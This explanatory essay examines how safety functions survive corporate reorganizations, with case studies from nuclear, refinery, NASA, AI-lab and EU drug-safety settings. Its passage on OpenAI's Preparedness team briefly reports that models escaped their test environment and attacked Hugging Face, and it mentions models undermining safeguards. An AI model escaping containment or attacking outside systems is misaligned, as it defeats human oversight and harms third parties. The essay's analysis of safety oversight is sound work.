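# How safety functions survive corporate reorganizations

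## What does it mean for a safety function to survive a reorganization?

Companies whose products can cause serious harm usually employ people to look for the danger and limit it. A drug maker has staff who collect reports of side effects, a bank has risk managers, a nuclear plant has engineers who review other engineers' plans, and the larger AI developers have teams that test models before release. Those people, with their duties and powers, make up a company's safety function. A reorganization is any change to who does what and who reports to whom, including acquisitions, changes of legal form, share listings, team mergers and layoffs. Most reorganizations have little to do with safety, but they can still leave a safety function much weaker without anyone intending it.

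Suppose an AI company plans to list its shares and wants to show investors a simpler structure, so it merges its 60-person safety team into its research division. Nobody loses a job, and the team keeps its name and current projects. But the team's leader, who used to report to the chief executive, now reports to the head of research, whose models the team assesses. OpenAI's changes in 2026 raised similar questions.

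After a reorganization, a company's press office could truthfully say that the safety function survived even if a member of the team could truthfully say that it didn't, because they would mean different things by "survived."

### Six tests

Six questions help separate those things. Several follow *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), the guidance that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors.

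*Does the work still have an owner?* An owner is a named person who is accountable if the work does not get done. The imaginary company passes this test because the head of the team is still in the job.

*Can that owner delay or stop a decision?* ONR's inspectors look for a function that can take its concerns to the top of the organization and advise managers to halt an activity. They also look for a requirement that the function agree before a plant returns to service. Managers can overrule advice, but they cannot go ahead without a consent that the rules require. In the imaginary company, the organization chart does not show whether the head of safety still has this power. If a written release policy lets the head of safety hold back a model, and the merger left that policy alone, the power survives, at least formally. If the power came only from being able to walk into the chief executive's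 office, it has probably gone.

*Who hires, pays and dismisses the owner?* The company fails on this question because the research executive now sets the pay of the person who may have to report that the executive's own model is not ready. ONR treats people as independent when they have no line responsibility for an activity, no vested interest in it and no earlier part in the decision. The head of the team may behave as before, but now risks lower pay for doing so.

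The information that reaches the safety function's owner may well improve, because people who sit with the researchers hear about a training run earlier than people in another building. People disagree about whether that closeness is worth the lost independence. Information also has to reach the board, which used to hear the team's findings from someone one step below the chief executive and now hears them through the research division.

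*What staff and money does the function have?* The team still has sixty people, but their salaries now come out of the research budget, so new safety hires compete with new researchers for funding. ONR expects staffing to match the organization's size and hazards, so the same sixty people could be too few once the company has twice as many models to test.

*Does the company keep the team's experience?* It does on the first day, but it can lose it later if people who disliked the change leave. Britain's general workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), warned in its 2003 information sheet *Organisational change and major accident hazards* that most sites depend on knowledge and relationships that nobody has written down. The sheet cites the chemical firm Hickson & Welch, where fires killed five employees in 1992 during the cleaning of a vessel of unstable sludge. After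 a recent reorganization, inexperienced team leaders had organized the job, and their area manager was overworked.

The team survived the merger but lost its independence. It may have kept or lost its authority, and an outsider who saw only the announcement could not tell which.

### How companies lose a safety function

A safety function most plainly fails to survive a reorganization when the company abolishes it. More often, the company merges the function into the unit it checks, divides it among several owners, leaves a key post empty, moves the staff away from where decisions are made, or cuts the budget. Legal duties can also be lost in a merger or sale. Real cases tend to combine several of these changes.

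Before BP merged with Amoco in 1999, Amoco had a central group for process safety, the discipline of preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases rather than slips and falls. The group reported to a senior vice president and wrote standards for the refineries. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), BP disbanded the group after the merger and gave most of its work to the separate business units. Voluntary committees filled part of the gap, mainly by sharing good practice informally. The refineries kept using Amoco's engineering specifications, but nobody updated them. These changes saved BP money. From 2001 to 2004, the process safety staff at the Texas City refinery belonged to a shared services group that served several plants, and they no longer reported directly to the head of the refinery. A separate panel led by James Baker, the former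 US secretary of state, found "a number of weak process safety voices" with no influence on strategy. In March 2005, an explosion at Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180.

The Board concluded that poorly managed mergers, leadership changes and budget cuts greatly increased the risk of catastrophe. It also found faulty instruments, tired operators and inadequate training at Texas City, so no one can say how much the reorganization contributed to the disaster. Because investigators write long reports about reorganizations that were followed by explosions, but not about uneventful ones, Texas City is good evidence of how a reorganization can cause damage but weak evidence of how often it does.

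NASA provides examples of most of the other routes. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that, before the shuttle broke up in January 1986, two NASA centres had put their safety offices under the units those offices were supposed to check. At Marshall, which was responsible for the booster rockets, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development. Marshall's safety workforce shrank while the number of flights rose. At headquarters, two members of the chief engineer's staff worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for 25 percent of his time and the other for 10 percent.

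NASA also had a Crew Safety Panel, which met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it with another body that took over neither its members nor its functions. The Commission concluded that the shuttle program had no focal point for flight safety after that. In 1983, a change to the reporting rules meant that the program's managers no longer heard about flight safety problems at the centers below them. The safety director at the Johnson center had proposed the change to streamline the system. Three years later, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference held the day before the launch.

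Lost legal duties are harder to spot because the organization chart can stay the same. A buyer of a company's assets generally takes on only the obligations it agrees to and those the law attaches to the product or the site. In a full merger, the surviving company inherits the other's debts and contracts, but the other's charter disappears. A safety promise that existed only in that charter is lost unless someone copies it into the surviving company's charter.

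### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies describe this kind of work using a scheme called the three lines of defence. The first line is the units that make and sell the product and manage the risks of doing so. The second line is specialists who support, monitor and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks both and answers to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors' professional body, revised the scheme in July 2020. *The Three Lines Model* explains that the IIA dropped the word "defence" because it was too narrow.

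Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, described how an AI company could adopt the scheme. He placed research leads and product managers in the first line, headed by the executives in charge of research and product development. On that reading, the imaginary company has moved its second line under the head of its first line.

The IIA's scheme allows companies to blend first and second line roles, and it leaves the structure to management and the board. The IIA also holds that the second line is "never fully independent from management", whoever it reports to, because its advice forms part of management's own decisions, so a chief risk officer with a direct line to the board is still a manager. Only the head of internal audit is independent of management, because the board should hire and fire that person.

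In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who knew the scheme said their organization followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He also collected the standard complaints: second-line staff drift toward the views of the profit-making staff they work beside, they see only what the first line chooses to show them, and when there are several layers of checkers, each may assume that another has caught the problem. He did not think these objections were reason enough to reject the scheme. For a company facing a reorganization, the scheme is mainly useful as a vocabulary for describing what has moved.

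### Four protective structures

Something firmer has to hold the function in place, and companies and governments have mainly used four structures.

| Structure | What it is | Who can undo it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reporting line | The head of safety answers to someone other than the managers whose work the safety staff check | The chief executive, or the board if the line runs to the board | An internal decision, sometimes a single memo |
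| Board committee | A group of directors with a defined task, such as overseeing safety | The full board | Normally a majority vote of the directors |
| Charter provision | A rule in the company's certificate of incorporation | The board and the shareholders together | In Delaware, the board proposes an amendment, the shareholders vote and the company files the new text with the state |
| Outside mandate | A duty that comes from a law, licence, settlement or agreement with a government | The legislature, regulator, court or government behind it | A new law, a change to the licence or a renegotiation; some agreements simply expire |

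Protections lower in the table can be removed only if more people outside management agree. But the differences can be smaller than they look. A founder with most of the votes can decide a charter amendment almost alone. A board can keep its safety committee but replace every member, and a regulator can keep a rule but stop enforcing it.

A structure can also be hard to repeal but cover little. A charter might require the company to have a safety committee but give the committee no power to delay a release. That requirement could last for decades and still leave five of the six tests unanswered.

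### Why safety work is easy to cut

Safety staff cost money every month, and when they succeed, no accident happens. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explained why that makes preventive work so vulnerable, drawing on more than a dozen case studies of companies in industries from semiconductors to oil. In their model, output depends on the hours people spend on production multiplied by the capability of the process, and capability decays unless people also spend time maintaining it.

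A crew that works 100 hours a week, 90 on production and 10 on maintenance, can raise output by 11 percent at once by moving the maintenance hours to production. Output then stays above its old level until capability has fallen by a tenth, which may take months. Repenning and Sterman call this interval a "grace period", and during it the decision looks like good management. When output eventually falls, the usual response is to push people to produce more, which leaves even less time for maintenance. Recovery is also slow. Repenning and Sterman cite studies that put the delay in improving a process at a few months for simple machine work and several years for something as complex as product development.

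They studied manufacturing and product development, not safety teams, so applying the model here is an extrapolation, though it seems a fair one. If anything, the problem is worse for safety, because somebody eventually notices the poor yields from a neglected machine, while a neglected safety function may give no warning before an accident. The Texas City explosion came six years after the Amoco merger. In the last of those years, BP's executives took comfort from falling rates of personal injury, which are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. NASA reduced its safety work after the shuttle's test flights had gone well and it had declared the vehicle operational. The Commission attributed this to a belief that "routine" flights would need less safety work.

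### The cost of blocking change

Companies should not freeze their safety functions in place. HSE's guidance describes reorganization as often an opportunity to improve safety, for instance by making clear who is accountable for what. The Challenger Commission called for a reorganization that included a strong central safety authority and a working panel for flight operations. A rule against any change to NASA's structure in 1985 would have kept the safety offices at Marshall and Kennedy in the same place in the organization.

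The alternative is to control how the change happens. HSE advises companies to list every person and task in the old organization, including occasional duties such as emergency response, and to check that each task has a competent owner with enough time in the new one. A version of this is compulsory for Britain's nuclear sites. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) sets out that each site's licence requires the operator to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety, and that ONR expects those structures to evolve. In the US, the Chemical Safety Board cites a 2002 survey in which only 44 percent of chemical processing companies covered organizational changes in their procedures for managing change. BP's own policy required its managers to consider safety when they reorganized, but at Texas City they generally did not follow it.

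## What happened to safety teams when AI companies reorganized?

Between 2023 and 2026, several leading AI companies closed, merged or moved teams that worked on the risks of their products. OpenAI accounts for most of the well-documented cases, because it reorganized often and reporters follow it closely.

Microsoft and Meta reorganized their teams first. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which had about 30 people in 2020, helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the team into product groups, and in March 2023 it laid off the remaining seven as part of 10,000 job cuts. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules, so it mainly lost the people who worked out how those rules applied to particular products. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the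 group that builds its generative AI products, where they worked for managers responsible for shipping products.

### OpenAI's teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), which relayed a report by The Information, the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams: Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness. OpenAI also had two smaller groups, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

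| Team | Task | Start | End | Lifespan | Stated reason | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | Deeper integration of the group into research | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Unclear | October 2024 | Unclear | The team's leader chose to leave | Other teams |
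| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone | September 2024 | Early 2026 | About 16 months | Routine reorganization | Its seven employees joined other teams |
| Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models and design ways to contain them | October 2023 | July 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies that it ended | 33 months, if it ended | Deeper integration of research, safety, security and model development | Separate leads for each subject, who report to the head of safety |
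| Safety Systems | Make the models that OpenAI releases safe to use | 2023 | Still operating | About three years so far | Not applicable | Under the Vice President of Research and Safety since July 2026 |

OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. When both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. If that is right, the team was failing the test of staff and money before it closed, while it still had its name, its leaders and a public promise of resources. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. He left that August for Anthropic, a rival developer that Leike had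 also joined. In under three months, OpenAI had lost all three people who had led the work.

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and moved its members to other teams. Brundage wanted to work on AI policy from outside the industry, with more freedom to publish, and said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. Departures and closures have coincided so often that it is hard to tell which caused which. A company can easily absorb a team that has lost its leader, but a leader may also leave because they expect the team to lose influence.

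OpenAI's Mission Alignment team began on September 25, 2024, the day that the company's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, announced her departure. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported the closure in February 2026, and OpenAI confirmed to Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, that it had given the members other roles. OpenAI had described the team broadly, as working to make AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values." But seven people whose task was to promote the company's mission probably had little say over whether a model was safe to release, so the closure may have mattered less than the headlines implied. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

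Safety Systems had at least three heads in the same period and outlasted the other teams. It also had the most routine job. OpenAI needs somebody to check each model before release, and a team whose regular work holds up other teams is harder to do without than one that studies problems several years away. This is only a guess based on one company, but we would expect it from Repenning and Sterman's account of why firms cut preventive work.

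### The merger of safety and research

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams and some of its research under one executive. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Wired report about a memo from Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer. Chen told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, with the new title of Vice President of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain would run Safety Systems while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement.

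OpenAI's July change looks a lot like the hypothetical merger in the previous section, in which the head of safety ends up working for the head of research. But Stan counted it as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research lead. If safety staff already reported to research, the July change reduced their independence less than a first merger would have.

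Glaese's title also makes one person accountable for both subjects, which could give safety an advocate among the senior researchers. But the same person has to choose between a research deadline and a safety concern when they conflict. Jain began the job as an interim head, which makes objecting to a superior's plans awkward, since the superior may have a say in who gets the permanent post.

Other safety leaders left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Heidecke's exit alongside that of Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had held the job for less than a year. But OpenAI was also losing commercial executives as it prepared to go public. Its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, left in August, and Fidji Simo, who had run its applications business, stopped working there full-time. Because the company was changing much of its leadership at once, the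 safety departures alone are not good evidence that it had singled out safety.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to CTech's summary of the story, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI divided the team's work among existing groups, with different teams responsible for areas such as cybersecurity and biological risks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development." The company had given much the same reason for dissolving its Superalignment team two years earlier.

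OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026), adding that OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety." Constantin's article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, had first presented the closure as fact. In an update, the publication acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment beforehand. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

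The Financial Times and OpenAI both describe an arrangement in which senior people each take one subject, so they disagree less than the headlines suggest. They differ over whether this arrangement is still a team, as OpenAI says, or the end of one, as the Financial Times reported. The answer depends on whether Preparedness still has its own members, manager and budget, which OpenAI's statement did not cover.

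The timing of the reorganization attracted attention because OpenAI had disclosed only weeks before that models had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The reorganization cannot have caused the escape, which happened earlier, when by all accounts the safety team still existed. Keeping a safety team therefore does not guarantee that it will catch the next problem.

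The six tests are more useful here than the argument over the word. The work has owners, unlike that of NASA's Crew Safety Panel, which nobody took over. OpenAI identified a lead for each of three subjects, with Jain above them. Those subjects match the three kinds of danger that the April 2025 version of OpenAI's written policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to track. That version also listed several further dangers for study, including models that undermine safeguards or act on their own for long periods. The Hugging Face incident resembles these more than a biological or chemical threat, and the spokesperson did not say who is responsible for them, though a short statement to a reporter may just have left them out. Still, one would expect a divided team to miss dangers that fall between the named subjects, and Constantin made a similar point in writing that no single team now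 held the whole picture.

The reorganization may have changed formal authority very little, because the Preparedness team had little to begin with. Under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee, the SSC, can oversee the result. A team that prepares evidence for other people's decisions can still have great influence, especially if its leader can insist on more testing. OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness and appointed one in early 2026. In August, the spokesperson mentioned Jain and the subject leads but not a head of Preparedness, and it is unclear whether anyone still has that job.

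Independence is the weakest point. The subject leads report to Jain, and under the July memo the safety teams report to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. So the people who assess whether a model is dangerous share a boss with people who build models. That would be true whether or not Preparedness survived as a unit, so the July merger matters more for independence than the more widely reported split.

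Brockman's reason is mainly about information. Specialists tend to learn things sooner when they sit with developers, and they may also find it easier to get a safeguard built. The board won't necessarily be better informed, because somebody first has to combine the findings on cyberattacks, biology and self-improvement into one picture. Jain is the obvious person to do this, but she also has to run Safety Systems.

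Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. It is unclear how much time the former team members spend on catastrophic risks now that other managers can give them work. The company has certainly lost experience. Heidecke had joined in 2021, and his job included the evaluations of dangerous abilities. A source told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff that the company was not focused enough, but one anonymous remark is not enough to establish how many people felt that way or whether they planned to leave.

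OpenAI therefore passes the ownership test, at least for the three main subjects, but does badly on independence and experience. An outsider would need to see internal documents to judge it on the other three tests.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

In OpenAI's next public dispute over safety staff, the company said on October 9, 2026, that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company described a "breach of trust" and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

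The researchers gave a different account in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in their own posts. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. The letter said Balesni was working across companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

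Both accounts could be partly true. A person whose job includes talking to outside evaluators can still send them something a confidentiality rule forbids, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who have become a nuisance. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presented the case as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators, which seems the fairest short description. Nobody outside the company can judge who was right without seeing the messages and the policy.

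The dismissals show why the third test covers who can dismiss safety staff, even though they were not a reorganization. OpenAI investigated, judged and removed the researchers without needing any outside body to agree. The researchers feared that the dismissals and the company's statements about them would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly. That could happen even if OpenAI was right about the breach. Employees who cannot tell exactly what the three did wrong have reason to share less with outside evaluators, including information they are allowed to share.

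### Google moves its responsibility team

Google's Responsible Innovation team, which checked internal projects against the company's AI principles, had been part of the global affairs division since 2022. In January 2024 the team lost its leader and Google began to restructure it, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which drew on four people familiar with the changes. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

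Three months later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in *Building for our AI future*, a note to employees, that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." He added that other responsibility teams had recently moved to a central Trust and Safety group.

In August 2026 Google decided to move DeepMind's responsibility team into global affairs, which handles the company's lobbying and public policy. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff about changes at DeepMind on August 5 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the team of roughly 90 people would move as part of a wider reorganization in early September.

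Besides writing principles, the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically, according to *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (Drecksler, 2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report by Erin Woo. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and limit what they could see of the work on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would better enable them to shape safety across its models and products.

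In 2024 Google wanted responsibility staff near the models, and in 2026 it wanted them near one another. These reasons support opposite decisions, but each is reasonable. Google makes many products from the same models, and a team outside DeepMind may find it easier to deal with all those products.

The effect on the team's independence is hard to judge. The team no longer works for the organization that builds Gemini and wants to release it, which is an improvement by ONR's standard. But that standard also rules out a vested interest. Global affairs has to defend Google to governments and the public, so its leaders may prefer a mild finding to an alarming one.

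The loss of information is the more immediate worry. Testers need early versions of a model, time with engineers who can explain them, and warning of what is coming next. Google can give people in global affairs all of this through formal rules, such as a right to test every model a set number of weeks before release, but colleagues in the same laboratory get some of it without asking. Google also refused some team members' requests to join research groups staying in DeepMind. That kept the team together for now, but people who wanted to stay close to the research may now look for jobs elsewhere.

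### Teams that stayed or grew

Anthropic offers the clearest examples of growth, partly through hiring from OpenAI. Leike joined in May 2024 to lead a new team working on much the same problems as Superalignment had. Anthropic's safety policy of September 2023 created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to make sure that the company follows the policy. The post survived its first handover in October 2024, when Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder. Kaplan was senior and had real authority, but he was also the chief science officer, so he helped to lead the research that the policy was supposed to restrain. A company can therefore do well on the first two tests and poorly on the third without closing or merging anything.

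In March 2026 Anthropic moved its Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in models, into a new Anthropic Institute with its researchers on economics and AI's effects on society. Jack Clark, the co-founder who had led its policy work, took charge of the institute. Five months later Google also placed people who test models for extreme risks under a leader from the policy side. Anthropic presented its change as an expansion. The company has lost safety leaders too, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards and resigned in February 2026.

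Google DeepMind's long-term AGI safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent so far in 2024. This growth received far less attention than Google's reorganization of its other responsibility teams during the same period.

The case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is less clear. SpaceX, the rocket company Musk also runs, acquired it in February 2026. Former employees told reporters that month that little remained of xAI's safety staff, and Musk replied that safety was everyone's job. Three people who had worked on safety at xAI had announced their departures before the acquisition, so the decline seems to have started earlier. There is no reliable public count of the safety staff before or after the acquisition. As it stands, Musk's answer fails the first test because he did not name an owner for safety.

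### How far to trust this record

Much of this history comes from a few original reports, mostly in the Financial Times, The Wall Street Journal, Wired, Platformer and The Information. Those reports often depend on leaked memos or unnamed employees. Other outlets repeat them, so ten articles about Preparedness may amount to one piece of evidence. OpenAI's denial changed the account of that case within a day.

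The public record also overrepresents bad news. Reporters may cover a safety team's closure, but they have little reason to write about a team whose work continues unchanged. DeepMind's growth figures are public only because its researchers included them in a post about their own work. Dividing the number of reported closures by the number of publicly known safety teams would exaggerate how often such teams fail, because it would leave out surviving teams that received no coverage.

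It is also unclear whether safety teams are shorter-lived than other teams. The OpenAI teams that lasted ten months and 16 months existed while the company was growing very fast and rearranging its commercial side as well. Nobody has published a comparison with the product and research teams that OpenAI started in the same years, which would be needed to show that safety work is especially fragile there.

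The history is also too short to connect any of these changes with harm. The Texas City explosion came years after BP's merger, while Google's move is only about three months old. Damage would show up sooner in figures such as how many people work full-time on catastrophic risks and how often their objections have delayed a release, but these figures are mostly internal.

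## How does drug safety law keep a monitoring function in place?

When OpenAI rearranged its safety work in the summer of 2026, outsiders could not tell whether anyone was still head of Preparedness. European regulators can tell who is in charge of monitoring safety at a drug company, because EU law requires every company that holds a medicine's licence to appoint a named person to that post and give the authorities that person's contact details. The company must keep the post filled however often it reorganizes.

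The drug industry's monitoring function is called pharmacovigilance. It collects and assesses reports of harm from medicines already in use. Trials before approval typically involve a few thousand patients, so they can easily miss a side effect that affects one person in 20,000. Companies find such effects later, from reports by doctors, pharmacists and patients. A single report seldom proves that a medicine caused the harm, because sick people also get worse for other reasons. Assessors therefore look for patterns across many reports, which they can do only if the reports reach them.

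### The person the law requires

Article 104 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines, sets out the basic duties, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) fills in the details. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and national regulators also write guidance, called Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (GVP), which ranks below both. Module I of GVP covers a company's monitoring system as a whole. *Decision No. 15/22.04.2013* (2013), the version adopted by Romania's regulator, NAMMD, explains that the module uses "shall" for legal requirements and "should" for advice on how to meet them.

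Under Article 104, the company must have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (QPPV) "permanently and continuously" at its disposal. The QPPV must live and work in the EU, and must set up and maintain the monitoring system. According to the legal text that EU Monitor reproduces, a company must prove that it has a QPPV to apply for a licence.

Under Module I, the QPPV keeps an overview of the safety of all the products in the system and makes sure that the company sends regulators the required documents and answers their questions fully and promptly. Regulators must be able to reach the QPPV or a deputy at any hour, so the company has to record who takes over when the QPPV is ill or on holiday.

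The law is less specific about the QPPV's power. The company must define the job in writing, show its place on an organization chart and make sure that the QPPV has enough authority to influence the monitoring work, but "enough" and "influence" can be interpreted broadly. These texts don't give the QPPV the power to stop the sale of a medicine. However, regulators can suspend a licence and can telephone the QPPV directly, so managers have a practical reason to listen to the QPPV.

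The rules give even less attention to independence. A QPPV may report to the head of research or to a commercial executive, and may be an outside contractor who serves several companies. The rules do not specify who sets the QPPV's pay. They also do not protect the QPPV from dismissal, whereas some banking rules try to protect chief risk officers. A company that dislikes its QPPV's advice can replace the QPPV as long as a qualified successor or deputy is ready to take over.

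The law requires a sufficient number of trained staff, and Module I makes managers responsible for adequate resources and for a way to pass safety concerns up the organization. A company that kept its QPPV but dismissed all of that person's staff would break the law. Neither text sets a minimum headcount, though, so a regulator would have to judge how many are enough.

### The master file

Each company must also keep a pharmacovigilance system master file, a detailed description of how it monitors its medicines. The file covers the organization, the databases, the quality checks and the work that outside firms do. According to a template from the German industry association Pharma Deutschland, it must also describe the QPPV's responsibilities in a way that shows sufficient authority, and include the QPPV's short CV and the arrangements for a deputy.

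The regulation requires the file to accurately reflect the system in place. Companies keep it where they do their main monitoring work in the EU or where the QPPV works, and inspectors can ask to see it at any time. If a regulator requests a copy, the company has seven days to send one. The company keeps a log of important changes from the last five years, with the date of each and the person responsible.

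The organization chart and change log are much better evidence of what a reorganization did than a press release. An inspector can compare the chart with the people who work at the company, then use the log to see what changed and when. AI companies keep no equivalent record that outsiders have a legal right to inspect.

However, the company writes the file itself, and according to EMA's *Draft guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices Module II*, changing its contents does not require an amendment to the medicine's licence. A company can therefore halve its safety department without asking permission. It has to update the file, but regulators may not learn of the cut until an inspector next reads it.

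*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) amended the rules, with most changes applying from February 2026. It modestly loosened record-keeping, so companies now need to record only major or critical departures from their procedures in the file. But it is stricter about outside contractors, to whom many companies have moved part of their monitoring. Contracts must set out each side's responsibilities and how they exchange safety data, and a contractor cannot pass the work to another firm without the licence holder's written consent. Audits must together cover all of the monitoring work, and auditors cannot be directly involved in the work they check.

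Regulators have since revised their inspection guideline to match. Taylor (2026), in *Euro Roundup*, reported that regulators can inspect a contractor even if its contract doesn't mention inspections. Otherwise, a company that moved its safety work to a contractor during a reorganization could leave regulators unable to inspect that work.

### Has the EU's reform changed the rules?

The EU has just replaced the laws on which this system rests. The new regulation and directive appeared in the EU's Official Journal on December 3, 2026, and enter into force on December 23, but most of their provisions will apply only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). Directive 2001/83/EC is one of the two acts they replace (*EU Pharma Package*, 2026), so its Article 104 will eventually cease to apply.

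The QPPV role will probably remain when the article is replaced. The Commission's April 2023 proposal kept both the QPPV and the master file in much the same words, and the negotiations that followed were mostly about other matters, such as how long to protect new medicines from competition. For now, a company that sells or merges its business has the same duties as before the reform, but one planning a deal for 2029 will need to base its plans on the new directive.

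### Following one medicine through a sale

Suppose that a small company sells a blood pressure tablet, along with 12 years of safety reports, to a larger rival.

Module I advises a company that plans to buy a product, or another company, to tell its QPPV as early as possible while it is still examining the purchase. The QPPV can then work out how much extra monitoring the tablet will need, ask the seller for particular data and request changes to the contract's safety terms. This is only guidance, and a buyer that wants to keep a deal secret has a reason to tell few people.

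If the rival buys the whole company, the same legal entity can keep the licence, and there may be no transfer to approve. If it buys only the tablet, the licence next has to change hands, and a regulator has to agree. For medicines with an EU-wide licence, a 1996 regulation requires the buyer to show that it can carry out all of a licence holder's duties and to identify its QPPV. So the regulator knows who will be responsible before the transfer takes effect.

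From that day, the buyer's QPPV is responsible for a medicine they may never have worked on. If the sale instead puts a new QPPV in charge of an existing monitoring system, that person should accept the responsibility in writing under GVP. The company records any change of QPPV in an EMA database and does not have to amend the licence. The trade article *Is an Update of the QPPV´s Contact Details a Variation?* explains this for contact details. However, the people who spent 12 years reading reports about the tablet may have stayed with the seller or lost their jobs, and no rule requires the buyer to hire them.

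The buyer then adds the tablet to its master file, along with any new sites, databases and contractors. This is mostly paperwork, but it makes somebody ask who will do each task. HSE recommends a similar exercise for chemical plants that reorganize.

Moving the safety database is harder. The seller's records may describe patients, doses and symptoms in fields that do not match the buyer's. If the transfer drops the old case numbers, a doctor's follow-up letter can look like a report about a new patient, or may not match any case. The two companies may also have to stop entering cases for a few days while they copy the data. Reports keep arriving, and the law still requires the company to report a serious case within 15 days of learning of it.

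Finally, the buyer has to make sure its contracts cover safety reports that still go to the seller. A distributor in a small country may know only the seller's address. Boxes printed with the seller's telephone number will stay in pharmacies and homes for months, so patients will keep calling the seller, whose staff no longer work on the tablet. These reports can be lost, even if both companies have a QPPV and an accurate master file, unless the sale agreement requires the seller to forward them and someone checks that it does.

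### What British inspectors find

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has published unusually detailed figures on its inspection findings. Britain has left the EU but still bases much of its system on EU rules. According to MHRA's *Good pharmacovigilance practice (GPvP)*, the agency chooses which companies to inspect largely by the risk factors in the EU's guidance. Those factors include mergers and acquisitions, a new QPPV and the transfer of safety data to another database, so regulators evidently think monitoring can go wrong during reorganizations.

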